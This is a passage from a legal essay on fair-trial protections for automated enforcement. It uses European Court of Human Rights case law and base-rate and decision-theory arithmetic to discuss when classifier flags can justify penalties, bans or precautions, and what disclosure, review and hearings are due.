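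Under *Engel*, the user's case depends on whether judges follow *Malige*, where losing licence points was partly a punishment, or *Matijašić*, where the resulting driving ban was not. Under *Mathews*, they could consider how reliably each violation was established, which is where strikes differ from traffic points. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the Court allowed Illinois to take away a truck driver's licence for repeated offences without a prior hearing, because he could have defended himself in court against each charge and did not dispute the convictions. A strike based on a classifier's output comes with no comparable assurance that the user broke the rules.

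The tests disagree most about the benefit stop, which is also the measure that can do the most harm. American judges would probably follow *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), in which a man lost his old-age pension after the government deported him for his former membership of the Communist Party. The Supreme Court found no punishment because the government had only withheld a benefit. Engel gives much the same result unless the agency threatens a fine. Under *Mathews*, the claimant has a strong case for procedural protection. The money may be their only income, as it was for the recipients in *Goldberg*, and an accusation of fraud depends on the claimant's honesty, which is hard to judge from written records.

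The tests give nearly the same result for the agent block. The firm has lost some convenience, and a hearing before the block would let the agent keep flooding the authority's servers. The firm's claim might not reach the balancing under *Mathews*, since permission to use an agent may not be property.

### A fixed line or a sliding scale

The best argument for a threshold is that some rights should not depend on how burdensome they are to provide. Once an accusation counts as criminal, the accuser has to prove it, and a government cannot reply that the presumption of innocence is too burdensome in small cases. A threshold also lets people look up roughly which protections they are owed before they decide whether to contest the accusation.

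Öztürk's case shows that a threshold test can still apply to a penalty relabelled as non-criminal, but *Hudson* shows that this depends on how much respect judges give the label. The other difficulty is that classifying a measure as criminal brings the whole set of criminal rights, which gives judges a reason to refuse the classification. This may account for some of the inconsistency that Goss criticises. Relaxing the guarantees for minor offences eases the problem only for people whose cases are classified as criminal.

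A balancing test suits harms that vary in degree, and it can take evidence about accuracy into account. Under *Mathews*, the error rate that Michigan's agency found in its own system would nearly decide the case. That rate is irrelevant under the Engel criteria, because whether an accusation counts as criminal doesn't depend on how reliable the accuser is.

But the test also weighs the government's costs, which automation distorts. Software can accuse another thousand people for almost nothing, while another thousand hearings cost the same as before. An agency that accuses 100,000 people can therefore claim a far heavier burden than one that accuses a hundred. A sensible judge would answer that the agency created the burden itself, but the test doesn't require that answer. What happened to Eldridge is also a reason to doubt the test. According to the dissent, his family lost their home and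 furniture after the payments stopped, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

In *Mathews* the Court judged the procedure by how it works for most people, so critics are slightly unfair when they say that judges reweigh the interests in every case. This approach makes outcomes more predictable, but it is hard on people in unusual circumstances, such as the Australians with irregular earnings whom Robodebt treated as debtors.

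The *Mathews* balancing test also leaves out blame. Two claimants who lose the same income for the same month have the same interest at stake, even if the agency miscalculated one claim and accused the other claimant of fraud. An accusation is a good reason to make the accuser prove it, whatever the sum, so judges could assign the burden of proof by asking only whether there is one. They could still weigh the size of the loss and the risk of error, which are better guides to how elaborate the procedure should be and whether it must come before the loss.

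### Can administrative law do without the label?

Much of administrative law protects people whether or not a measure is classed as criminal. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares how eleven legal systems would treat a demand for extra tax and a fraud penalty. The taxpayer's income is the same as the year before, and the authority's only stated reason is that an algorithm produced the decision. In Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, the lack of reasons would be enough to annul it. In Estonia the authority would have to prove the decision correct, and in Germany the demand could fail for lack of evidence.

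Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, finds a common core of safeguards across the same research project, including access to information, a way to contest the result and human supervision. She proposes classifying decisions as human, automated or hybrid, instead of the traditional division by whether officials have discretion. Her test would directly cover the benefit stop, much as the GDPR covers automated decisions that significantly affect someone. But an authority could turn an automated decision into a hybrid one by having an employee approve it, and Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff took part.

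French law shows what can go wrong when an accusation brings no extra rights. Someone affected by an administrative algorithm can normally ask for its criteria, their weighting and its source code. De Bellis explains that an exception for preventing offences would deny the source code to a taxpayer accused of fraud through the algorithm. Someone the authority had merely overcharged could therefore see more of the evidence than someone it had accused of fraud, although a defendant's right to the evidence should grow with the seriousness of the charge.

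## How sure must a system be before it punishes?

Some doubt usually remains even after an accused person has seen the evidence and answered it. In criminal cases, the presumption of innocence determines who loses because of that doubt. According to the European Court of Human Rights, judges must not start from the idea that the accused committed the offence, the prosecution must prove its case, and any doubt must benefit the accused. The presumption only settles who must produce the evidence and who loses if there isn't enough. It doesn't require anyone to believe that the accused is probably innocent, and prosecutors bring charges because they believe the opposite.

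Automated enforcement often reverses both rules, because a user whose appeal is inconclusive stays locked out. A private company is allowed to work this way, but a public authority imposing a criminal penalty is not. The Court does let the authority presume some things without proving them.

### When may the law presume guilt from a fact?

The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). In July 1979 Amosi Salabiaku went to an airport near Paris to collect a parcel of African food. An airline official showed him a padlocked trunk with no name on it and advised him to leave it alone because it might contain prohibited goods. He took it through the customs channel for people with nothing to declare, and officers found 10 kilograms of cannabis under a false bottom. A food parcel with his name on it later turned up in Brussels.

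A French appeal court acquitted him of importing drugs, since he might honestly have taken the trunk for his own. But it upheld a fine of 100,000 francs for smuggling, because customs law presumed that anyone possessing contraband was liable for it. The Strasbourg judges unanimously found no breach. They reasoned that every legal system uses presumptions, but that a state must keep them within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French courts could acquit someone who could not possibly have known what a package contained. They had also looked at the facts of his case, including the warning he ignored, instead of applying the presumption automatically.

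In *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights applied the same limits to a traffic fine. Joost Falk was fined 240 guilders, about €109, because someone driving his car had failed to give way to a pedestrian. He gave the prosecutor the driver's name and address, but still had to pay. Under Dutch law, the registered owner pays if the police had no realistic chance to identify the driver on the spot. The owner can then try to recover the money from the driver, but Falk had little hope of this because he was bankrupt and had fallen out with the driver.

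The Court dismissed his complaint. Such fines were small, and owners could contest them before a court with full jurisdiction. They could also escape liability by showing, for example, that someone had taken the car against their will or that they had already sold it. The judges endorsed the Dutch Supreme Court's reasoning, including its assumption that most drivers own the car they drive, and noted that the rule made owners answer for their own decision to lend a car.

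Two Austrian cases went the other way. In *Telfner v. Austria* (2001), a car had slightly injured a man who noted its registration number but could not tell whether the driver was a man or a woman. The car belonged to Thomas Telfner's mother. The police believed that he was its main user, and he had not slept at home that night. He denied driving and said nothing more, and the Austrian courts convicted him. The European Court of Human Rights objected that his sister also used the car, and that the evidence was too weak to call for an explanation from him. It found that the Austrian courts had shifted the burden of proof to him by demanding one.

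In *Krumpholz v. Austria* (2010), a radar device recorded a car at 181 kilometres an hour where the limit was 130. The authority asked the owner who had been driving, and when he did not reply, it fined him for speeding. The Human Rights Law Centre's *‘Deeming’ Traffic Offences Breaches Right to Presumption of Innocence and Silence* reports that the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of his rights to silence and the presumption of innocence. A state may therefore make owners pay because they own the car, but it may not treat ownership as proof that they were driving.

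An authority that penalises people based on a classifier's output also presumes guilt from a fact. It establishes that someone resembles past violators and infers that this person broke the rule. This inference is harder to defend than the one in *Falk*, because the Dutch parliament enacted that presumption openly and listed the defences, whereas a classifier's operator creates its own presumption by choosing a cut-off score. Falk also knew what he had to disprove, while a user who does not know what triggered the flag has no comparable chance to rebut it. A permanent ban is also a far heavier penalty than Falk's €109 fine.

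The European Court of Human Rights considered something close to a classifier in *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a man of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, essentially because he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the authorities linked to the group they blame for the attempted coup of 2016. The Court accepted that he had used ByLock and that many people may have used it for the organisation's purposes. But it held that judges could not draw decisive conclusions about every user from what some users had done, and found that the Turkish approach had created "an almost automatic presumption of guilt".

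The Grand Chamber based this finding on Article 7, which forbids punishment without law, because the Turkish offence required knowledge and intent and nobody had examined whether he had either. The European Court of Human Rights has since applied the ruling to 239 more applications, according to its *Judgment concerning Türkiye*. In May 2026, *Yasak v. Türkiye* extended the requirement of individual proof to a man convicted largely because of his role in the same movement's educational work.

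### Why can an accurate classifier be wrong about most of the people it flags?

A hypothetical platform has 10 million accounts, of which 0.1 per cent, or 10,000, violate a certain rule. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 9,900 violators and 49,950 of the 9,990,000 innocent accounts, so only about 17 per cent of its flags are correct.

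The platform could truthfully advertise that its software classifies 99.5 per cent of accounts correctly, even though five out of six bans would hit innocent users. It is easy to confuse the 0.5 per cent chance that an innocent account is flagged with the 83 per cent chance that a flagged account is innocent.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common the violation is, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same:

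| Accounts that violate the rule | Guilty accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,000 | 49,500 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 49,950 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 990 | 49,995 | 2% |

The most serious accusations, such as terrorism, usually concern very rare conduct. A classifier that is accurate enough to detect spam could therefore be wrong about nearly everyone it accuses of terrorism.

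More evidence can increase the share of accusations that are correct. Before any flag, the odds that an account in the example is guilty are 1 to 999. A flag is 198 times as likely for a violator as for an innocent user (99 per cent divided by 0.5 per cent), so it raises the odds to 198 to 999, or roughly 1 to 5. Suppose a second check, using different information, confirms 90 per cent of the flagged violators but only 1 per cent of the flagged innocent accounts. That multiplies the odds by 90. The platform then accuses 8,910 guilty accounts and about 500 innocent ones, so about 95 per cent of its accusations are correct, but another 990 violators escape.

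The second check helps this much only if its errors have different causes from the classifier's. If the unusual habits that misled the classifier also mislead the second check, it might confirm 20 per cent of the innocent accounts instead of 1 per cent, and only 47 per cent of the accusations would be correct. An employee who reviews the same signals after seeing the classifier's result may well do no better.

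Internet connection records had proved misleading in the ByLock cases because some people had connected to the app's server without meaning to. In Yalçınkaya's case, the Turkish courts also had his phone records and data from the server itself. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that these separate sources together established that he had used the app. It still found his trial unfair, partly because the Turkish courts had ignored his request for an independent examination of the server data.

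A missing reply is also poor evidence of guilt. Suppose 80 per cent of violators ignore a notice about their account, and so do 60 per cent of innocent users, many of whom never saw it. Then 21 per cent of accusations against users who don't reply are correct, compared with 17 per cent of all accusations. This supports the result in *Telfner*, where the judges would have allowed an inference from the accused's silence only if the evidence left no other common-sense explanation than that he had no answer. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, recorded fraud because claimants had not replied.

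All of these calculations require the operator to know how common violations are. It can estimate this by thoroughly examining a random sample of accounts, including ones it never flagged. Successful appeals are a bad substitute, because many innocent people give up or never appeal.

### How high should the threshold be?

Decision theory gives a simple answer that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that someone is guilty, C_FP the cost of a false positive, and C_FN the cost of a missed violation. If the authority acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because it may be punishing an innocent person. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN, because it may be letting a violator go. It should act when the first cost is lower than the second:

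(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as missing a violator, the system needs to be at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure of guilt before it punishes. The threshold is 99 per cent if punishing an innocent person is a hundred times as bad, and 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad. In the invented example, the classifier's flag alone falls far short of 91 per cent, but the flag and an independent second check together exceed it.

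William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. His ratio counts people, whereas the formula's ten-to-one ratio compares the harm of punishing an innocent user with the harm of missing a violator. After the independent check, the platform misses 1,090 violators in total and punishes about 500 innocent users, so only about two guilty people go free for every innocent one punished, even though every ban met the 91 per cent threshold.

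The threshold depends on whose losses the formula includes. Wrongly banning a user of a free service costs the company almost nothing, while missing a spammer costs it money and leads to complaints. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set a low threshold. The formula can justify a punishment only if C_FP includes what the innocent person loses.

Setting the threshold by comparing the harm of the two errors would also require the least proof against people accused of the worst crimes. If missing a terrorist is ten times as bad as punishing an innocent person, the threshold falls to 9 per cent. Criminal law rejects that result, and in *Yalçınkaya* the Court stressed that the guarantees of Article 7 apply just as strictly in terrorism cases. The standard of proof should instead depend on what the measure achieves. Most of the harm from missing a terrorist comes from what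 that person does next, which a precaution may be able to prevent. A lower standard of proof for the precaution does not justify a lower one for the punishment.

A reversible precaution can justify a low threshold because it does little harm to an innocent person. Suppose a platform suspects that a thief has taken over an account, and that wrongly locking it for an hour would do a tenth of the harm of leaving a real thief inside. The lock is then justified if the probability of theft is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A flag that is right 17 per cent of the time is enough for the lock, but would be far too weak to justify a ban.

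The justification weakens as the lock continues, because an innocent owner loses more each day. Once the harm from a wrong lock rises from a tenth to a fifth of the harm a thief would do, the threshold reaches about 17 per cent and the original flag barely meets it. After that, the platform must get better evidence or reopen the account. A lock that destroys someone's income or deletes their data was never fully reversible.

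A principled objection to the formula is that the presumption of innocence is a right, yet the formula accepts wrongful punishments if enough violators are caught. But any standard of proof short of certainty accepts some wrongful punishments, and an authority that writes down the ratio at least has to defend it. The ratio should not change who has to produce the evidence.

### Can statistics about a group prove one person's guilt?

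Some people would reject a ban even at 99 per cent certainty if the figure came only from statistics about people like the accused. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated this objection with a thought experiment, given here with more extreme numbers than his. The organisers of a rodeo sold only ten tickets, but 1,000 people are watching. Any spectator chosen at random has a 99 per cent chance of having got in without paying, yet it seems wrong to fine that spectator, and even worse to fine all 1,000. Many people who object to these fines would accept one based on an eyewitness who is right 95 per cent of the time.

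One explanation, defended by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, is that evidence should be causally connected to what the accused did. If the spectator had bought a ticket, the witness would normally not have reported a gatecrasher, but the sales figures would have looked almost the same. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher have added a practical reason. If sales figures are enough for a fine, buying a ticket does not protect anyone from being fined, so the fine gives people no reason to obey the rule.

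The usual reply, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer has developed at length, is that all evidence relies on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness because people who saw something from that distance, in that light, are usually right. Banning statistical evidence would therefore exclude almost all evidence, or draw an arbitrary line between numbers and hunches. Refusing a reliable statistic in favour of a less reliable witness would also lead courts to punish more innocent people. This reply shows that numbers are not the problem, but it doesn't explain why relying on the statistic still seems wrong in the rodeo case.

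Thomson's distinction is more useful for classifiers, because their outputs vary a great deal. When software matches an uploaded picture to a known illegal image, the evidence exists because of what someone did with the account, like a witness's report. When it flags an account because it is new, idle or in a certain country, the evidence is closer to the ticket sales. Most systems probably mix the two, so an operator relying on a flag needs to know which features produced it. Flags based on background traits also tend to hit the same innocent people repeatedly, because the traits persist after a successful appeal.

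The Strasbourg cases fit neither position perfectly. In *Falk*, the court relied partly on a generalisation about drivers and owners, but the fine was small and the law penalised owners for their own choice. In *Yalçınkaya*, where the accused faced a terrorism conviction, the court refused to accept a generalisation about an app's users in place of proof of one user's intent. A generalisation can also be good enough for choosing whom to check, since a check that finds nothing should burden the person little.

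### Does the presumption apply before a charge?

Officials usually calculate risk scores before any criminal charge, when the European Court of Human Rights does not normally apply the presumption of innocence. It made an exception in *Batiashvili v. Georgia* (2019), where the authorities were involved in manipulating evidence to suggest a crime shortly before they brought charges. If there are no criminal proceedings, a person whom officials call a criminal has to rely on other rights, such as the protection of private life. Even after a charge, officials may generally describe someone as a suspect as long as they do not declare the person guilty, so a risk score would usually be allowed then too.

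Blount's *Applying the Presumption of Innocence to Policing with AI* argues that protection should start earlier. It concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to estimate where crimes will happen or who may commit them. Police records often don't show whether an arrest ended in a conviction, so a person's score may rise because of an accusation that a court rejected. Blount adds that these scores influence whom officers stop and arrest, and that the process resembles a criminal investigation, except that it produces a category of suspects instead of a single suspect.

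The article relies on rulings that protect people after a trial. In *Rushiti v. Austria* (2000), the Court held that authorities may not even voice suspicions of guilt once an acquittal is final. *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) was about police keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. The Court worried about the stigma of being treated like a convicted person, but it decided the case under the right to private life.

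The legal basis for Blount's argument has since weakened. In *Nealon and Hallam v. the United Kingdom* (2024), the Grand Chamber adopted a narrower test. Authorities dealing with someone after an acquittal or a dropped case now breach the presumption of innocence only if they impute criminal liability, which means expressing the opinion that the person is guilty by the criminal standard of proof. A score that estimates future risk does not do that. The ruling also concerns later proceedings linked to the criminal case, and routine screening is hardly a proceeding.

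Extending the full presumption of innocence to screening would also cause practical problems. Authorities often check a tax return or benefit claim to look for proof they do not yet have, so they could not begin if they had to prove guilt first.

But Blount's point about acquittals does not depend on where the presumption begins. An arrest that ended in an acquittal may show more about where the police were looking than about what the person did, so it should add little or nothing to the odds of guilt. If the software counts it anyway, officers may stop the same person more often and create new records, which push the score up again. Those later records are not the independent evidence they look like, because they come partly from the first score.

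## Which safeguards should follow, and how strict must they be?

A measure can count as criminal without requiring the procedure of a murder trial. In a case about a Finnish mechanic's tax bill, the European Court of Human Rights explained how far the guarantees can be relaxed.

Esa Jussila ran a car-repair workshop in Tampere. In 1998 the tax office found his receipts and invoices inadequate, estimated his income itself, and charged him more VAT plus a 10 per cent surcharge of €308.80. He asked the administrative court for an oral hearing so he could question the tax inspector and call his own expert. The court collected written statements from the inspector and the expert, let him comment on the inspector's, and ruled against him without a hearing.

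In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights treated a small tax surcharge as a criminal charge because its purpose was to punish and deter. But the court added that tax surcharges lie outside "the hard core of criminal law", so the guarantees that come with a criminal charge "will not necessarily apply with their full stringency". It found that Jussila had not needed a hearing, because no witness's credibility was at issue, little money was at stake, and he had been able to answer everything in writing.

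Only ten of the seventeen judges accepted both parts of this reasoning. Four thought the surcharge was not criminal. The other three thought every criminal charge requires an oral hearing, and one of them, Loukis Loucaides, asked where anyone could draw the line around the hard core. He mentioned offences that look minor but can bring serious sanctions for a repeat offender. Strike systems work the same way, so a court that relaxed the procedure for each small strike could end up approving a ban that nobody had properly examined.

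*Case of Aničić v. Serbia* (2026) shows that the European Court of Human Rights can accept limited safeguards when an offence is minor. A Serbian lorry driver had collided with a car whose driver was severely drunk. The police blamed the lorry driver, and a court fined him about €280, suspended his licence for five months and gave him nine penalty points. The court refused to consider a report from his own expert, who blamed the other driver. Four of the seven European Court judges found no breach, partly because the offence was minor. The three dissenters pointed out that the offence carried up to 30 days in prison, that the man drove for a living and that the report already existed.

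The dissenters' approach is better for automated enforcement because they considered what the accused stood to lose and how small a burden the safeguard would have been. Neither can be judged from the label "minor". The European Court of Human Rights also accepts in its guide that several defects can together make a trial unfair, even if none would do so alone. An authority therefore cannot justify each shortcut separately and ignore the combined effect.

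### When may an authority punish first?

People receive automated fines before a judge has seen the case. The Strasbourg Court allows this on one condition, which it developed mainly in Italian cases.

In 2003 Italy's competition authority fined Menarini, which sells diabetes tests, €6 million for fixing prices and dividing up the market. Bronckers and Vallery explain that lawyers had long doubted whether such enforcement was compatible with a fair trial, because the courts traditionally checked only whether a decision was legal and left the authority wide discretion. In *A. Menarini Diagnostics S.R.L. c. Italie* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 6 to the fine but found no breach. The Portuguese law firm MLGTS attributes this result to the later review by a court with full jurisdiction over facts, law and penalty.

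*Grande Stevens and Others v. Italy* (2014) tested that condition more thoroughly. Italy's stock-market regulator, CONSOB, had penalised several people and companies for misleading press releases about a deal with the bank Merrill Lynch. The European Court of Human Rights found CONSOB's procedure seriously flawed. The accused never saw the final report on which the decision rested, and CONSOB did not invite them to the meeting that decided their case. The commission that imposed the penalties was also not impartial, because it was under the same chairman as the separate office that had investigated the accused.

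None of this was enough for a breach, because the accused could appeal to the Turin Court of Appeal, which could overturn the decision on any question of fact or law and did reduce some of the fines. Italy lost this part of the case only because that court had not sat in public. The Court thought a public hearing was necessary because the facts were in dispute and the accusation threatened people's reputations. A later public hearing before Italy's highest court could not make up for the lack of one in Turin, because the highest court could not re-examine the facts.

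The European Court of Human Rights reached the same result in *Case of Mereghetti v. Italy* (2025), which concerned a €41,000 fine from the Bank of Italy. The director who won had waited eleven years since the fine. The Court awarded him €1,000 towards his costs and did not order Italy to repay the fine. In *Edizioni Del Roma Societa Cooperativa A.R.L* (2020), the Court found that an unfair procedure before the regulator did not lead to a breach, because two courts with full jurisdiction had heard the case in public.

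The reviewing court also has to use its powers. In *Produkcija Plus v. Slovenia*, the European Court of Human Rights (2018) found a breach after the Slovenian Supreme Court refused to hear witnesses whose evidence was essential.

Software may therefore issue a fine without a judge, provided that a judge can later decide whether the person broke the rule. A court that checks only whether the authority used an approved system and followed its own procedure does not exercise full jurisdiction. The judge must be free to conclude that the system was wrong about this person, and must have enough information about the system to do so.

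Delay can make such a review worthless. In *Janosevic v. Sweden* (2002), the Court accepted that a state may collect a surcharge before a court has ruled on it, but only within reasonable limits. Sweden breached Article 6 because its authorities took so long that Janosevic was bankrupt before any court had examined the surcharge. Slovenia avoids this problem for minor offences by normally suspending the fine when someone requests judicial review.

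### Rules and accusations that people can understand

People need to know in advance what can lead to a penalty, and Article 7 of the Convention requires this for criminal measures. Automated enforcement complicates it because there are usually two rules, the one the authority publishes and the one the software applies. In Dunnagan's case, Google's notice cited a rule about networks of accounts, while the software had apparently reacted to an idle account and a gifted trial. Those signs may justify a check, but a penalty requires proof that the person did what the published rule forbids.

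Hamuľáková and Horvat argue that legal rules need to be precise and unambiguous before anyone builds them into an AI system. A speed limit meets that standard, but a ban on harassment depends on context. According to De Bellis, Estonian law similarly lets the authority issue an order automatically only if software can verify all the conditions for it. When a rule requires judgement, software can find possible breaches, but a person should decide whether they are breaches.

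The accusation must be specific too. *Suhadolc v. Slovenia* (2011), an ordinary traffic case at the European Court of Human Rights, offers a good model. Police stopped Uroš Suhadolc for driving at 76 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone, and a breath test showed too much alcohol. They wrote two reports on the spot. The speeding report recorded the time, the place, the device, the result and the number of the officer's certificate to use the device. Police also gave him a written notice of the charges and five days to reply.

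Five days was acceptable for Suhadolc because he had been there and knew what the charges were about. Someone facing an automated accusation over last year's bank records needs longer, because they may have to ask a former employer for documents. In *Grande Stevens*, CONSOB gave the accused thirty days to comment on a supplementary note, and the Court considered that sufficient.

### What should the accused see?

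Software can produce an equivalent of the undisclosed report in *Grande Stevens*, such as a case summary or score that an official relies on to make a decision. The accused should see it, because otherwise they can respond only to the original evidence and not to what the official read.

The accused also needs a way to challenge how the system works. Suhadolc argued that the laser device should not have been used in the dark and that police radio might have disturbed the breath test. The police could answer him because Slovenia's metrology institute had confirmed that this type of laser device met the technical requirements, and tests had shown that radios and mobile phones did not affect breathalysers. The Strasbourg Court accepted a written procedure in these circumstances.

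A fraud classifier rarely comes with comparable evidence, and its errors are harder to test for than radio interference. An authority could commission an outside body to measure how often the classifier is wrong, and give the results to anyone who contests a penalty. Chinese law already requires a legal and technical review of the electronic equipment agencies use to record offences, according to De Bellis, although that rule is easier to apply to a camera than to a classifier.

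Publishing the source code would help specialists more than the accused. Ferrari Zumbini points out that full disclosure can overwhelm people with technical material, when they mostly need to understand the reasoning behind their own result. But specialists can use the code to find faults that affect thousands of people. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave the non-profit organisation Civio access to the code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a welfare subsidy. Ferrari Zumbini found that most of the legal systems she compared put transparency ahead of a supplier's trade secrets when a decision affects someone's rights.

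A serious objection to disclosure is that it also helps people evade detection. Suppose a platform tells a user that it closed their account because nineteen banned accounts had used the same computer. An innocent user can reply that the computer is in a public library, but a spammer would learn from the same explanation to buy another computer.

The objection is strongest against publishing detection methods in advance. An authority can keep its thresholds and the weight of each signal secret and still show accused people the facts about their own case. When the Strasbourg Court assesses whether a trial was fair, it gives weight to the public interest in investigating the offence, but not to the point of destroying the essence of the defence. Having an independent examiner review the secret material would be a weaker substitute for disclosure, because the examiner does not know about the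 library. If an authority cannot disclose any of its evidence, it should take a reversible precaution instead of punishing.

### A hearing before or after

Most accused people can answer adequately in writing. Whether they also need an oral hearing depends mainly on what is in dispute. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach in Suhadolc's case, which depended on readings from devices, or in Jussila's, which depended on bookkeeping. In a 2023 ruling, it did find a breach, because a local court had accepted officers' findings without hearing anyone. The accused had not expressly asked for a hearing, but he had asked the court to examine all the witnesses.

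The Court has been inconsistent about how rare written procedures should be. In *Jussila* it held that courts may refuse a hearing in more than rare cases. The English text of *Grande Stevens* cites the same paragraph of *Jussila* for the view that they may refuse one "only in rare cases". For minor offences, the Court's practice is closer to *Jussila*.

A classifier's output is closer to an officer's suspicion than to a device's reading, and an accusation of fraud usually depends on what the person knew or intended, which a number can't measure. A person accused in this way should have a hearing if they ask for one, with someone present who understands the system and can answer questions about it.

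Urgent threats are the main reason to act before hearing anyone. A platform that finds a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face should remove it at once, and a bank that sees a thief emptying an account should stop the payments. Suhadolc's case again shows how an authority can do this fairly. The police stopped him from driving that evening because a drunk driver is an immediate danger. The fine and penalty points came nearly three months later, after he had replied to the charges.

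Separating the precaution from the punishment in this way answers most of the objection, as long as the restriction expires within days unless the authority first hears the person and justifies an extension.

### Must a human decide?

Article 6 of the Convention does not expressly require a human to take the first decision. The Strasbourg Court has let tax offices, police forces and regulators impose penalties because a court could review them afterwards, and the same reasoning would probably cover a fine issued by software. Under the Convention, the only human a person can insist on is a judge. Stricter requirements come from other law, such as the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, also requires that a human be able to check an automated decision and confirm or reject it.

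A reviewer's power to disagree matters more than their presence. Hamuľáková and Horvat write that an official who receives a draft decision from software may find it right, partly right or entirely wrong. The official must be free to reach any of these conclusions and change the decision accordingly. An official who has two minutes per case and sees only the score can realistically conclude only that the draft is right.

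An authority could show that its reviewers have this freedom in practice by publishing how often they reject the software's result and how long they spend on each case. A rejection rate near zero would mean either that the software is almost perfect or that the reviewers are not properly checking its results. The authority could find out which by mixing in cases where it already knows the software's result is wrong.

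Human review also does not guarantee independence. People handled the whole CONSOB case, and the regulator still failed the test of impartiality. An employee who reviews appeals can correct many mistakes but still works for the accuser. A serious penalty therefore needs both a person inside the organisation who can reverse it quickly and someone outside who can reverse it if the organisation will not.

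The usual objection is cost. If users contested 1 per cent of the 914.5 million pieces of content that Facebook removed in three months, and a reviewer spent five minutes on a written review of each, the company would need about 1,900 full-time reviewers, assuming each worked 400 hours over the three months. Holding an hour-long hearing for every contested removal would take nearly 23,000. A large company can afford the written reviews but could reasonably refuse the hearings. A small forum could probably afford neither at that scale.

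Cost is thus a good reason to reserve hearings for serious penalties, and to provide them on request. Finland's experience suggests that the number of requests stays manageable. Between 2000 and 2006, people asked its eight administrative courts for an oral hearing in 603 tax cases, and the courts granted 129. By comparison, the Helsinki court alone dealt with 4,232 tax cases in 2005. Some people may not have asked because they expected a refusal, so demand could be higher if courts granted hearings more readily.

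Cost is a poor reason to abolish review. In *Jussila* the Strasbourg Court was not convinced that a tax system needs to remove procedural safeguards to work effectively. An organisation that saves money by automating accusations can spend part of the savings on checking the ones people contest.

### One act, one proportionate penalty

Full jurisdiction covers the penalty as well as the finding of guilt. This matters for automation because fixed penalties are the easiest to program. A fixed fine prevents software from choosing amounts arbitrarily, but it is the same whether someone forgot one receipt or hid a year's income. The judge or reviewer should therefore be able to reduce it, even if the software cannot.

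People can also face several penalties for the same conduct. The principle of *ne bis in idem*, which was at issue in *Bonda*, protects against this. It is set out in Article 4 of Protocol No. 7, a later addition to the Convention, and covers a tax surcharge followed by a prosecution, since both can be criminal under the Engel criteria. The rule does not bind every Convention state. By 2016, Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United Kingdom had not ratified the protocol, although the EU has its own version of the rule.

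*A and B v. Norway* (2016) concerned two men who had failed to declare income, in one case about 3.3 million kroner earned abroad. In November 2008 the tax authorities imposed a penalty on that man of 30 per cent of the unpaid tax, and in March 2009 a court sentenced him to a year in prison for tax fraud over the same omission. The European Court of Human Rights found no double punishment, because the two proceedings formed a single, coherent response.

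The Court looks for several connections between the proceedings:

- They should serve complementary purposes. In Norway, the tax penalty supported a system that depends on millions of accurate returns, while the prosecution dealt with deliberate fraud.
- The person should be able to foresee that the same conduct may lead to both.
- The authorities should avoid collecting and assessing the same evidence twice.
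- The later penalty should take account of the earlier one, which the Court treated as the most important of these factors. The Norwegian judge had done so.
- The proceedings should be close enough in time that the person does not face years of uncertainty.

The Court linked this test to *Jussila*. An administrative penalty that carries little stigma combines more easily with a prosecution than one that resembles a criminal trial. But the two cannot always be combined. In *Case of Bragi Guðmundur Kristjánsson v. Iceland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that a tax surcharge and a later conviction had too little connection in substance and time, and that the two investigations overlapped considerably. Greece lost two cases after its courts upheld heavy fines for customs offences even though criminal courts had already acquitted the accused of them.

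Sharing evidence is risky when the evidence comes from software. If a tax office, a benefits agency and a prosecutor all rely on one mistaken data match, each will appear to confirm the others. They should share the underlying records, so that nobody has to prove the same thing three times, but each should remain free to reject the match and should tell the others if it does.

### From a deleted post to a shared flag

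The four measures in the table show how safeguards can increase with the harm. In each case, a private platform or bank in the EU takes the measure. What would change if a public authority took it is discussed after the table.

| Measure | Required by law now | Proposed by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Content removal | Reasons and, on larger platforms, a complaint procedure | The number of strikes so far, and a copy of the post for the appeal |
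| Temporary restriction | The same, and in Germany normally a chance to reply first | An end date, and automatic release if nobody reviews the case in time |
| Permanent ban | The same as for a restriction | Proof by the company, disclosure of its evidence, a human decision beforehand and an outside reviewer who can reverse it |
| Shared flag | Data protection rights, and full defence rights if the state brings a charge | A chance to answer before the flag is shared, and corrections that reach every recipient |

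Deleting a post requires the fewest safeguards, because the platform can restore it, the loss is usually small, and the main evidence is the post itself, which the author and the reviewer can both read. Software can therefore remove the post first, with a written review if the author objects. That would probably satisfy Article 6 even if a public authority imposed a small fine with the removal, as long as a court could decide the case afresh. If the removal counts towards a ban, the notice should give the number of strikes, and the platform must keep the post so that the strike can be checked if a ban follows.

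A temporary restriction harms the user more the longer it lasts, so its safeguards should depend on its duration. No general rule lifts the restriction when the platform fails to decide. Lifting it automatically would make the platform bear the consequences of its own delay, and the platform could still extend the restriction by explaining what danger remains. A public authority could act as quickly as the Belgian prosecutor in *Escoubet*, but it should expect the criminal limb to apply if the restriction lasts eighteen months, as in *Nilsson*.

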